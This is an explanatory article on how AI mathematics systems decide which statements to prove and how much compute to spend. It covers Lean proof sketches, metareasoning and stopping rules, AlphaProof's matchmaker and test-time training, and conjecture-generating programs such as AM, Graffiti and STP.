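# How AI mathematics systems choose what to prove and how much compute to spend

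## What a mathematics system must decide besides the proof itself

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Most current systems pair a language model, which writes candidate proofs, with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Software called a *harness* supplies the model's tools, memory, budget and stopping rule. These systems now work on published open problems as well as competition questions, and they use enough paid computing that someone has to ration it.

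Finding the steps of a proof is therefore only part of the job. Someone or something has to pick the statement, divide the computing among possible lines of attack, and decide when a problem has cost enough. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics, count choosing questions and developing conjectures as parts of research in their own right. (A *conjecture* is a statement that nobody has proved yet, whether a published open problem or an auxiliary statement that a system proposes to itself.)

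### Lean, goals and proof sketches

Lean is both a formal language for mathematics and the program that checks what people and machines write in it. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean reference manual, the design keeps the *kernel*, the part that everyone has to trust, very small.

A *goal* in Lean is a statement that still lacks a proof, together with the assumptions available for proving it. The user or the language model issues commands called *tactics*. According to the Lean manual, a tactic either fails or replaces the goal with smaller *subgoals*, and the proof is complete when no subgoals remain. The kernel then checks the proof separately, so a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, not a false theorem.

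Nobody has to write a proof from top to bottom. Here is an unfinished proof that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n:

```lean
theorem main (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have even_case : n % 2 = 0 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have odd_case : n % 2 = 1 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  rcases Nat.mod_two_eq_zero_or_one n with h | h
  · exact even_case h
  · exact odd_case h
```

According to the manual of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, `sorry` is a temporary placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean prints a warning wherever a proof uses it. A file like this one, which compiles but leaves some goals open, is a *proof sketch*. The last three lines show that the theorem follows from the even case and the odd case, which still need to be proved.

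Many provers ask a language model to break a problem into lemmas and explain how they combine, as one of the prompts in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) does. The system in *Turing Agent* (2026) accepts a split only after Lean has verified that the subgoals imply the parent goal, and can then give independent subgoals to several agents at once. This check establishes that the split is logically valid, but not that the subgoals are true or easier to prove than the theorem. For example, a sketch compiles even if its only subgoal repeats the theorem word for word.

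Lean either accepts or rejects a finished proof. Acceptance settles the formal statement, but rejection shows only that this particular text is not a proof. The statement may be false or too hard for the system, or the attempt may have been unlucky. The statement may also be independent of Lean's axioms, so that neither it nor its negation has a proof, a remote possibility that *OEIS Open* (2026) mentions for its own collection of conjectures. Budgeting compute would be far easier if a rejection showed which of these was the reason.

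A pass can also mislead if the formal statement does not express the intended problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in Lean, calls such a statement a *misformalization* and sorts the cases by whether the fault lies in the translation of a clear source, in a source that leaves out details, or in a source that misstates the problem. An audit in *h1* (2026), a paper on a prover of that name, found a misformalization of Erdős problem 507, which concerns the smallest area of a triangle with corners in a set of points. The formal version used signed areas, which can be negative, and let corners coincide, so a proof of it would not establish the geometric result. Misformalization also affects how compute is allocated, because any rule that directs compute toward easily proved statements will favor those made easy by accident. The choice of problems can reduce the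 risk. *OEIS Open* uses conjectures about integer sequences, which are relatively unlikely to be misformalized because their statements mostly involve integers and elementary operations on them.

### Object level, meta level and three scales of choice

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) illustrates two levels of decision with a game-playing program. The object-level problem is which move to make, and the metalevel problem is which lines of play to explore first. The border is a little different for a theorem prover, whose "move" is just handing over a proof. *Object-level search* looks for the steps of a proof of one fixed statement. A *meta-level choice* is a decision about that search, such as which statement to work on, how much compute to spend, or when to stop. Picking a tactic for the odd case above is part of object-level search, while deciding to give that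 case ten more attempts is a meta-level choice. Plans are near the border, because inventing a case split is mathematics, but preferring one split to another because it will probably take less compute is a meta-level choice.

These choices occur at three scales, and at each scale the decision can come from a fixed formula, a learned estimator (a statistical model fitted to records of earlier attempts), the language model itself, or a person.

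The largest-scale decision is which problem to work on. A person can choose it. A formula can give every problem on a list the same number of attempts, as the common benchmark measure pass@k (the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves) assumes. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof has a scheduler for its training problems. A learned estimator could rank a list by predicted chance of success. A language model can also select problems. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* come from a corpus of 2,649, from which an earlier team used Google's model Gemini to select 500. The team set the criteria in its prompt, which asked for problems that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proving.

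Within a problem, the system has to choose a plan and then a lemma to prove. There may be several possible plans; the theorem above, for example, could also be proved by induction on n. Only one plan has to succeed, but it succeeds only if all of its lemmas are proved. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that stores plans and lemmas in an AND/OR graph and uses a language model to estimate how much effort each lemma will take before trying to prove it. An advance estimate of how much effort a goal will take, or how promising it is, is called a *value function*. The paper contrasts this approach with LEAP, which explores such a graph in a fixed, depth-first order, and with Quarry, which uses a simple linear model to rank plans by how likely standard automation is to finish them.

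Other systems leave the judgment to the agent doing the proving. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), which turns long published proofs into Lean, the proving agent can report that a lemma is too hard, and a second agent then adds simpler helper lemmas. The proving agent can also judge a lemma not viable, and the system prunes it. People influence decisions at this scale through the material they provide. For example, whoever supplies the informal proof that *Turing Agent* starts from has already chosen most of the plan.

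The smallest-scale decision is whether to continue, restart or stop. In *MerLean-Prover* (2026), a separate checking agent answers a true/false question, and the answer determines whether the system retries the same statement or revises the plan. This loop runs until the proof is complete or an external condition stops it. Jain and colleagues also describe a prover in which a linear model determines when to restart from a new plan. The simplest method is a fixed cap in dollars or hours, which a person sets before the run without knowing how it will go.

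### The value of a computation

The standard theory of how to make these decisions predates language models by decades. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of a search as a decision, just like an action in the world. Each step uses compute, and its benefit is how much it improves the final decision. This approach became known as rational metareasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes metareasoning as working out how to solve a problem, as distinct from solving it.

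The central quantity is the *value of computation*, the expected gain from one more computation minus a penalty for the resources it uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it more fully as the improvement from performing that computation and continuing optimally, minus the penalty for the whole sequence. The resulting rule is to perform the computation with the highest value and stop when none has a positive value.

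For a single attempt at a proof the formula is simple. If the attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and the proof would be worth R, then its value, taken by itself, is

pR − c

and the attempt pays when R is greater than c/p. Two of these quantities are at least matters of fact. R is not, since mathematics has no price list, and somebody has to say what a proof is worth compared with other uses of the money. A benchmark that counts solved problems has in effect made every R equal.

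Russell and Wefald valued each step "taken by itself", as if it were the last, and showed in the same paper that this assumption is untenable in general. Their program for the board game Othello nevertheless soundly beat a standard search that used the same evaluation of positions. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) reports that a refined version won six of eight games against that standard method searching six moves deep, while examining 76,371 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a tiny sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold reduction in positions examined.

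### What to try first

Suppose a theorem has two possible routes to a proof, and either would do. Route A costs $40 to try and works half the time. Route B costs $10 and works one time in five. The routes are independent, and the system will try both if it must. Then the chance of ending up with a proof is 60 percent in either order, and only the expected bill differs:

- B first: $10, plus an 80 percent chance of also paying $40, which makes $42.
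- A first: $40, plus a 50 percent chance of also paying $10, which makes $45.

The general rule is to try routes in order of their chance of success per dollar. Route B goes first because it offers 2 percentage points per dollar and A offers 1.25, even though A is much more likely to work.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, derived this as a special case of a broader result. In his model, each closed box holds an unknown reward and has a fee for opening it, and the searcher keeps only the best reward found. Each box has a "reservation price", the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation price next, and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. When every box holds either nothing or the same prize R, and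 delay carries no penalty, the reservation price is R − c/p, which is R − 80 for route A and R − 50 for route B. If the proof is worth $60, the reservation prices are −$20 for A and $10 for B, so route B is worth trying and route A is not, even after B has failed.

The logic reverses when a plan depends on several lemmas. Suppose a plan needs both lemma X and lemma Y, so failing to prove either one ends the plan. An attempt to prove X costs $40 and fails half the time, while an attempt to prove Y costs $10 and fails one time in ten.

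- X first: $40, plus a 50 percent chance of going on to pay $10, which makes $45.
- Y first: $10, plus a 90 percent chance of going on to pay $40, which makes $46.

This time the expensive item goes first because it has the higher chance of failure per dollar. If the plan is going to fail, it's better to find out before paying for the rest. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of how to order costly tests, gives both rules for independent tests. When one success is enough, the tests run in ascending order of cost divided by chance of success. When one failure is fatal, they run in ascending order of cost divided by chance of failure. A prover that always took the open goal that needs the least compute would order alternative routes correctly, but it would use the wrong order for lemmas that must all be proved.

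The two-lemma plan also shows why looking only one step ahead is not enough. Suppose the theorem is worth $200. The plan proves both lemmas 45 percent of the time, so it brings in $90 on average and costs $45 on average, which makes it well worth starting. But proving only one of the lemmas earns nothing. A one-step rule values each attempt as if it were the last computation, so it counts lemma X as a $40 loss and lemma Y as a $10 loss, and rejects the plan. Hay and colleagues point out that one-step rules in general tend to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

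The orders in these examples differ in cost by only a few dollars, and the difference depends on probabilities that nobody observes directly. If route B worked one time in eight instead of one in five, both orders would cost $45. Among other limits, Weitzman noted that the rule doesn't allow for learning about one box from another, searching in parallel, or stopping halfway. All three come up in mathematics, where a failed attempt on one route may reveal an obstacle that also blocks the other, and harnesses run many agents at once and can interrupt any of them. Weitzman still thought something like the rule should remain part of any optimal sequential search, so it seems a sensible default here, open to correction.

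### When to give up

In the ordering examples, a failure was final. With a language model it usually isn't, because a second attempt at the same goal may take a different path. The system must therefore decide how many failed attempts to allow before it gives up on a goal.

A system might face a problem that has a 0.5 probability of being solvable, meaning within reach of this system by this method. Each attempt costs $20 and solves a solvable problem half the time, independently of earlier attempts. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.25, and is worth making if the proof is worth more than $20/0.25, or $80. Each failure is evidence that the problem is out of reach. The probability that the problem is solvable and the first three attempts fail is 0.5 × 0.5³, or 0.0625. The probability that it is unsolvable and they fail is 0.5, since attempts on an unsolvable problem always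 fail. After three failures, the probability that the problem is solvable is therefore 0.0625/0.5625, or about 0.11.

| Failures so far | Chance that the problem is solvable | Chance that the next attempt works | The next attempt pays if the proof is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | $120 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | $200 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | $360 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | $680 |

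A proof worth $100 justifies one attempt, and a proof worth $400 justifies four. The calculation excludes the $60 spent on three failed attempts, because that money is lost whatever happens next. The failures matter only as evidence about whether another attempt would succeed.

Looking one step ahead gives the right answer here, unlike in the two-lemma plan. Each failure makes the next attempt harder to justify, so if an attempt isn't worth its compute now, it can't lead to a later one that is. Hay and colleagues prove more generally that stopping is optimal if the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation that could follow.

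They also give an example in which the news can be good as well as bad. The evidence can keep returning to an even balance, so the best policy may run past any given limit, although its average running time is bounded. A prover that occasionally proves a lemma is arguably in the same position. It may use more compute than the theorem was worth even if no decision to continue was a mistake.

Running attempts in parallel gives an earlier answer but costs more on average. Four simultaneous attempts at the problem in the table always cost $80. Making up to four attempts in sequence, and stopping at the first success, has the same 47 percent chance of producing a proof but costs $58.75 on average.

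The calculation is most sensitive to the starting probability. An operator who began 90 percent sure that the problem was solvable would still put the chance at 53 percent after three failures, and would pay for a fourth attempt if the proof were worth more than about $76. After the same three failures, the operator in the table would pay for another attempt only if the proof were worth more than $360. Lean's verdicts can't establish which operator started from the better estimate. Deciding that requires records of similar problems, or the judgment of a model or mathematician that has read this one.

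## AlphaProof: a scheduler for training problems and extra training on one hard problem

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, records its successes and failures on each training problem and uses a fixed formula to set the next compute budget from that record. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes the system. More than a year earlier, AlphaProof had helped to earn a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The system's three main parts are a neural network that reads a Lean goal and suggests tactics, a tree search that tries them in Lean, and reinforcement learning that trains the network on the proofs found, so that the next search starts from better suggestions.

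AlphaProof's budgets count *simulations*, which are single rounds of the search. In each one, the program follows the tree of goals it has reached so far to a promising goal, samples a few tactics for it (six in the published settings), runs them in Lean, and updates its estimates along the path. The same network provides the estimates by predicting how far each goal is from a finished proof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that when a tactic leaves several subgoals, the search turns first to the one with the worst estimate. This is similar to the rule for a plan whose lemmas must all hold, which puts the lemma with the highest chance of failure per dollar first. The rules differ because a bad estimate reflects the length of a proof as well as doubt about finding one, and a longer proof is a reason to try a lemma later.

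The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, according to the table that Hubert and colleagues published, though the *Lectures* give 30 billion. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the network was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, then trained on 300,000 pairs of a Lean goal and a tactic, and then trained by reinforcement learning on 80 million formal statements that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical prose. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the number of original problems as about one million. If the two figures describe the same collection, each problem has about 80 formal versions on average, and some of those are bound to misstate the original problem.

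### How the matchmaker picks a problem

With 80 million statements to train on, something has to decide which one the prover tries next and how hard it tries. Hubert and colleagues call this component the *matchmaker*. Each round has four steps:

1. The matchmaker draws a statement at random, with a higher weight for some statements than for others.
2. It decides, with even odds, whether the prover should try to prove the statement or to disprove it.
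3. It sets the number of simulations from the number of earlier failures.
4. After the attempt it updates the statement's record, which may move the statement into another category and so change its weight.

There are four categories.

| Category | Record so far | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | New, or proved on some attempts and not on others | 1.0 |
| Undecided | At least 8 attempts without a proof or disproof | 0.1 |
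| Fully proved | Proved at least 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | Lean has accepted a disproof | 0 |

The weights and the two thresholds, `trust_count` (8) and `trust_count_proved` (12), come from the supplementary tables of Hubert and colleagues. The middle column follows *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which rebuilds the matchmaker for a small open prover and describes it as a simple heuristic.

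Suppose the pool held 1,000 statements, of which 100 were interesting, 600 undecided, 200 fully proved and 100 disproved. The total weight would be 100 + 60 + 0.2, or 160.2. About 62 percent of draws would go to the interesting statements and 37 percent to the undecided ones, while one of the fully proved statements would come up about once in 800 draws. Each category's share of the effort depends on how many statements it holds as well as on its weight, so the shares change as the prover improves and statements change category.

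Here, a statement is "interesting" if the outcome of the prover's next attempt is uncertain, whether or not a mathematician would care about the statement. This definition suits training, where the reward R in the formula pR − c is an improvement in the prover rather than the proof itself. The prover has little left to learn from statements it always proves, and statements it never proves provide no successes to reinforce.

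Other developers select training problems on similar grounds. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a filter for Nvidia's Nemotron model that kept only the 9,597 problems the model solved in one, two or three of four attempts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a looser filter for ByteDance's prover, which dropped any problem the prover had proved more than three times in a light trial run. These filters sort problems before training starts, whereas AlphaProof's matchmaker keeps sorting them throughout. Nemotron's filter discarded every problem the model had never solved, Seed-Prover's kept them all, and AlphaProof keeps them at a tenth of the normal weight.

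A weight of a tenth seems a reasonable compromise, because eight attempts are weak evidence. If the prover could prove a statement one time in ten, it would still fail all eight attempts with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, and the statement would be left undecided. The network also keeps training between attempts, so old failures become weaker evidence about the current prover. But once Lean has accepted a disproof, no further training will make the statement provable, so a weight of zero is right. Another attempt at a fully proved statement can still turn up a shorter proof, and the training rewards short proofs. For this reason, Kripner and Straka's matchmaker also cuts the weight of any theorem that already has a one-tactic proof, since no shorter one can exist.

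AlphaProof spends half of its attempts on each statement trying to disprove it. This wastes compute on true statements, which have no disproof, but many of the machine-translated statements may be false by accident. If the prover only tried to prove statements, the false ones would stay undecided and use compute until the end of training. A disproof removes a false statement from the pool and gives the network another verified proof to train on.

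### How the budget grows

The first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations. Each failure multiplies the budget by 1.17, up to a cap of 16,000, so after f failures the budget is

min(250 × 1.17ᶠ, 16,000)

The cap is 64 times the starting budget. The budget reaches it after 27 failures, since 1.17²⁶ is about 59 and 1.17²⁷ is about 69. By then the failed attempts may have used about 100,500 simulations in total, roughly the same as six attempts at the maximum budget.

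This growth partly offsets the falling weight at first, and more than offsets it after enough failures. After eight failures, a statement becomes undecided and comes up a tenth as often as a new one, but its budget has grown to 3.5 times the original, so on average it gets about a third as many simulations as a new statement. After 15 failures, the undecided statement's budget is more than ten times the original, and it gets more simulations than a new one. At the cap, it gets 6.4 times as many.

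That is the reverse of the $20 attempts in the previous section, where every failure made the next attempt harder to justify. Those attempts were identical, but here later attempts can use more simulations and a better-trained network, so a search that fails after 250 simulations is weak evidence about what 16,000 would do. However, the cap limits only the size of each attempt, not the number of attempts. A statement that is true but far beyond the prover, or one that has neither a proof nor a disproof, keeps its weight of 0.1 and its 16,000 simulations per attempt for as long as training lasts.

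### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof has a second method, *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), for problems it still cannot solve. TTRL continues the prover's training on variants of the specific problem. According to Hubert and colleagues, the system generates and learns from millions of these variants.

The system writes formal statements related to the target problem, such as special cases and weaker versions, and the prover attempts them. Each proof that passes Lean becomes training material. The updated prover then tries again and may now solve problems that were too hard before. Google DeepMind says that it ran this loop at the 2024 olympiad on "self-generated variations of the contest problems until a full solution could be found".

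Problem 2 of that olympiad illustrates how a variant could help. It asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only such pair is a = b = 1. An obvious variant sets b = 1, so the two numbers become aⁿ + 1 and a + 1.

- When n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1.
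- When n is even, aⁿ + 1 is 2 more than a multiple of a + 1, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2.

The two values can agree only if a + 1 is at most 2, which forces a = 1. The full problem yields to the same idea, with ab + 1 in place of a + 1 and a more careful choice of exponents in place of odd and even. A prover trained on the short proof would have a better chance of trying the main step of the long one. (This variant is only an example. It may or may not have been among AlphaProof's own.)

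The variants don't need to be formalized as carefully as the target problem. A false, trivial or misformalized variant wastes some of the prover's compute but doesn't make the answer less reliable, because Lean checks the final proof against the original statement. The system can therefore generate many variants and let the matchmaker sort them.

The matchmaker runs during TTRL with more aggressive settings. The first attempt gets 125 simulations and each failure doubles the budget, so it reaches 16,000 after seven failures. (The published table has only a dash for the TTRL cap, which apparently means the cap is the same as in the main training.) The seven failed attempts together use at most 15,875 simulations, slightly less than the budget for the next attempt alone. A statement also becomes undecided after five attempts instead of eight. Slow budget growth suits the main training, where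 compute used on one of the 80 million statements is unavailable for many others. In TTRL the operator has already decided to use a lot of compute on a single problem, so there is less reason to raise the budget slowly.

The learning settings differ too. During TTRL, a quarter of the training data comes from outside the current run, compared with a tenth in the main training. This outside data consists of human-written Mathlib proofs and samples of the main model. The larger share is probably meant to keep a network that trains for days on one narrow topic from losing its general skill. The table lists a limit of up to 2.5 million training steps for TTRL, compared with 1 million for the main reinforcement learning run.

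Most other methods that spend extra compute on one problem leave the model unchanged. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a paper on test-time learning for open problems, contrasts TTRL with systems that evolve programs or prompts and keep what they have found in the text that the model reads. TTRL instead changes the network that makes the next attempt.

### The 2024 olympiad

People translated the six problems of the 2024 olympiad into Lean by hand, which reduced the risk of misformalization. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and Lean needs a definite statement to check. A reader in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, opened by Wieser (2025), quotes the team's explanation that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, produced hundreds of candidate answers, including the correct one for each of the four problems. AlphaProof could then try to prove or disprove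 the candidates. Disproving them saves a great deal of compute, since nearly every candidate is wrong and each wrong one might otherwise take a full search.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

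The students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind reports that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. These elapsed times can't be converted into amounts of compute because DeepMind's account doesn't give the number of chips used on each problem. The account also doesn't explain what ended the work on the combinatorics problems. A loop that runs until it finds a full solution won't stop by itself on a problem it can't solve, so presumably a person or a deadline stopped it.

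The *Nature* paper includes AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2, but a chart in the same paper marks the problem as unsolved. A reader asked about this in Wieser's thread in February 2026, and nobody had answered by the end of that month. The chart may show a separate run with a fixed budget.

### What a thousandfold increase in compute bought

The contest was a single trial on six problems. For a larger test, Hubert and colleagues ran AlphaProof on a set of past olympiad problems in Lean and reported the share it solved at different compute budgets. These budgets are measured in TPU-hours or TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's machine-learning chips and a TPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.

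| Budget per problem | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% |
| 50 TPU-days, with TTRL | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% |
| 500 TPU-days, with TTRL | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% |

Increasing the budget a thousandfold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, raises the solve rate by 19.5 percentage points in algebra, 14.4 in number theory, and only 6.8 in combinatorics. The share of remaining problems that the extra compute solves is a better guide to where to allocate more than the relative gain in solve rate, which is largest in combinatorics, where the rate rises by half. If the larger budget solves every problem that the smaller one does, it also solves 42 percent of the remaining problems in algebra, 37 percent in number theory, and 8 percent in combinatorics.

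The same figures can be used to estimate the compute needed for each additional proof. In combinatorics, 824 of every 1,000 problems are still unsolved at 50 TPU-days per problem. Raising the budget to 500 gives each of these up to 450 more TPU-days and yields 27 new proofs, or about 13,700 TPU-days per new proof. The table below repeats the calculation for each step. These are upper estimates because a run that succeeds early needn't use its whole budget.

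| Increase in budget | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours | 3.3 TPU-days per extra proof | 19 | 1.3 |
| 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days | 160 | 1,040 | 210 |
| 50 to 500 TPU-days | 3,100 | 13,700 | 2,500 |

At an assumed price of $1 per TPU-hour, an extra proof at the last step costs about $59,000 in number theory, $74,000 in algebra and $330,000 in combinatorics. If every proof counted equally, the compute used for the last combinatorics problems would be far more useful on the algebra problems that had received only 12 TPU-hours. The evaluation gave every problem the same budget, which is the right way to measure a system but a poor way to get the most proofs from a fixed number of chips.

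The reason combinatorics responds so weakly is less clear. One explanation is that its olympiad problems often depend on an unusual construction or point of view that routine manipulation won't supply. *alphaproof and the imo*, an essay on the 2024 solutions, offers some support for this. It describes AlphaProof's proof of the hardest problem it solved as "a complete grind" and the problems it missed as requiring more creativity. If this explanation is right, compute helps most on problems that a long chain of ordinary steps can solve. Another possible explanation is that combinatorics problems are awkward to state in Lean, so the prover may have had fewer good examples to train on. The solve rates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

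More compute may still help in subjects where AlphaProof starts with a low solve rate. Hubert and colleagues also tested it on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, where linear algebra began almost as badly as combinatorics did on the olympiad set. Increasing search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, or 360 times the compute, raised the linear algebra solve rate only from 16.5 to 16.7 percent. With TTRL, it rose to 27.8 percent at 50 TPU-days and 38.9 percent at 500. The percentages fit a set of only 18 problems, of which the prover solved three, then five, then seven, but the pattern suggests that the gains came from the extra training and not just the extra time.

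This may be because a tree search can only combine the tactics its network suggests. If the network hardly ever suggests a step the proof needs, more simulations mostly explore more wrong paths. *Reap* (2026) tested a lightweight prover on 244 competition problems, changing only the search budget. With at most 512 simulations per search and 32 searches per problem, the prover solved 188. With 8,192 simulations, sixteen times as many, it solved 195. TTRL can change which steps the network suggests, which may be why AlphaProof's algebra score rose faster after TTRL was introduced than under search alone. It gained 14.8 points from a hundredfold increase in compute with TTRL, compared with 8.3 points from the earlier 360-fold increase. In number theory, however, the score rose 22.7 points from search alone and only 9 from the move to TTRL. So even within one system, the best use of extra compute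 depends on the kind of problem, which AlphaProof's formula does not take into account.

All of these scores are now out of date. At the same assumed price, 500 TPU-days comes to $12,000 for one problem. *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates that *Seed-Prover 1.5*, which solves 86 percent of a Putnam benchmark, costs about $168 per problem, and it lists a newer system, AlephProver, at 94 percent for $54. Costs have since fallen even more steeply. On a set of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, a cheap open-weight model in the *h1* harness matches AlphaProof's 50 solved problems at an estimated maximum cost below $0.30 per problem. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), a larger agent now uses AlphaProof as a component, giving it the open goals of a proof sketch.

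### How much of this is choice

The matchmaker makes a vast number of meta-level choices about which statement gets the next simulations and how many, but people determined how it makes them when they fixed the constants. Nothing in the published settings adjusts the 1.17, the 0.1 or the cap of 16,000 in response to how well they work, and the same values apply to an inequality and to a problem about colorings. The solve rates measure the whole system, so they don't show how good these values are. Kripner and Straka's open prover uses a similar scheduler and solves 50.8 percent of a standard set of competition problems with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute, but that result doesn't isolate the scheduler's effect either.

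The matchmaker also uses very little information. Its published settings depend only on how many times the prover has tried a statement and whether it succeeded, so an attempt that closed every subgoal but one counts as a failure, just like one that made no progress. AlphaProof has better information available, because its network estimates how far each goal is from a proof (a value function in the sense of the previous section). This estimate guides the search within a proof, but the matchmaker's settings don't refer to it, so it seems to play no part in deciding which statements to try again.

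The matchmaker's rule has the advantage of adapting to new results. When the prover first proves an undecided statement, the matchmaker marks it as interesting again and gives it ten times as many attempts. As the prover improves, this happens to harder and harder statements, which creates a curriculum that nobody planned in advance. The rule also takes almost no compute, which matters with 80 million statements to rank. A more careful estimate of each statement's prospects would be worthwhile only if it saved more compute than it used.

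People made the larger decisions. They chose the olympiad as the target, decided that its problems were worth days of TTRL, and set the budget for the benchmark runs at 50 or 500 TPU-days. AlphaProof had no procedure for comparing two hard problems and giving the compute to the more promising one, a decision that the table of compute figures would have informed.

AlphaProof comes closest to choosing what to prove when it generates variants in TTRL. The system itself writes the special cases of Problem 2 that might be worth proving, and these determine what the prover practices on for the next several days. But it writes them in bulk and the same formula selects among them, and a variant is useful in this setup only as a step toward a problem that a person picked.

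## Programs that propose their own conjectures

Some programs choose their own statements to work on, beyond variants of a problem that a person picked. Such a program needs a way to score a statement before it has a proof, and the first well-known one couldn't prove anything.

### AM and Graffiti

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. The program started with about 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for building new concepts and judging how interesting they were. It kept an *agenda*, a list of possible tasks such as finding examples of a new concept. Each task had a priority number, which AM calculated from the strength of the reasons for doing the task and the interest of the concepts involved. AM ran the task with the highest priority next, and the same number determined how much computer time and memory the task could use before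 AM gave up on it.

AM rated a concept more interesting if it had some examples but not too many, or if AM had reached it in two unrelated ways. It also had a rule for examining extreme cases. Whole numbers with very few divisors are one such case, and those with exactly two are the primes. AM also reached unique factorization and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, and AM's only evidence for a conjecture was that it held in the examples AM had tried.

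It is doubtful how much of this success came from the scores. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna pointed out inconsistencies in Lenat's accounts of how AM worked, and argued that some rules looked tailored to a particular discovery. Lenat and John Seely Brown gave another explanation that year. AM made new concepts by altering short programs in the language Lisp, and short Lisp programs correspond to mathematical ideas unusually often. If so, AM would have found something worth keeping even with mediocre scoring. The underlying problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers didn't specify is still unsolved, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026).

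Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points joined by edges) and discarded any that failed on a graph in its collection. Far too many inequalities passed that test, so Fajtlowicz added filters. The best known, called Dalmatian, keeps a new inequality only if it gives a sharper bound than every earlier one on at least one stored graph.

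The *independence number* of a graph is the size of the largest set of points in which no two are joined by an edge. Two possible lower bounds for it are the graph's radius (the number of steps needed to reach every point from the most central one) and the average distance between points.

| Stored graph | Independence number | Radius | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
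| Path of four points | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Star with four arms | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |

If the program already has the radius bound and has stored only the triangle and the path, Dalmatian rejects the average-distance bound because it is no sharper on either graph. Once the star is in the collection, Dalmatian accepts the bound. Both bounds hold for every connected graph, and the graph theorist Fan Chung published a proof of the average-distance bound, a Graffiti conjecture, in 1988. Dalmatian selects conjectures that add information to what the program already has, regardless of how hard they are to prove. Graffiti only proposed conjectures, leaving the proofs to people and later to other programs. AlphaProof Nexus proved one in 2026.

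### One role proposes, another proves

A program that tries to prove its own conjectures can also score them by how often it succeeds. In *self-play*, a conjecturer proposes statements, a prover attempts them, and the results train both.

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with an untrained network and the axioms of a small formal system, such as arithmetic or group theory. It rewards the network for conjectures that are hard for the current prover but still provable. It restricts the network's output so that every conjecture is well formed, and uses tree search to look for proofs. A failed search has often proved other statements, which Minimo adds to its training data as successes.

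Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, note that Minimo ran for only five rounds, in a simplified setting with a finite choice of proof steps. Their own system, STP, starts from a pretrained language model and works in full Lean. Each round goes as follows:

1. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, its proof, and a lemma from that proof. It writes a related conjecture.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in a fixed dataset, with the attempts split about equally between the two groups.
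3. Lean checks the attempts. Correct proofs train the prover, except for statements it already proves at least half the time.
4. A conjecture trains the conjecturer if between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeeded and the proof uses the lemma from step 1.

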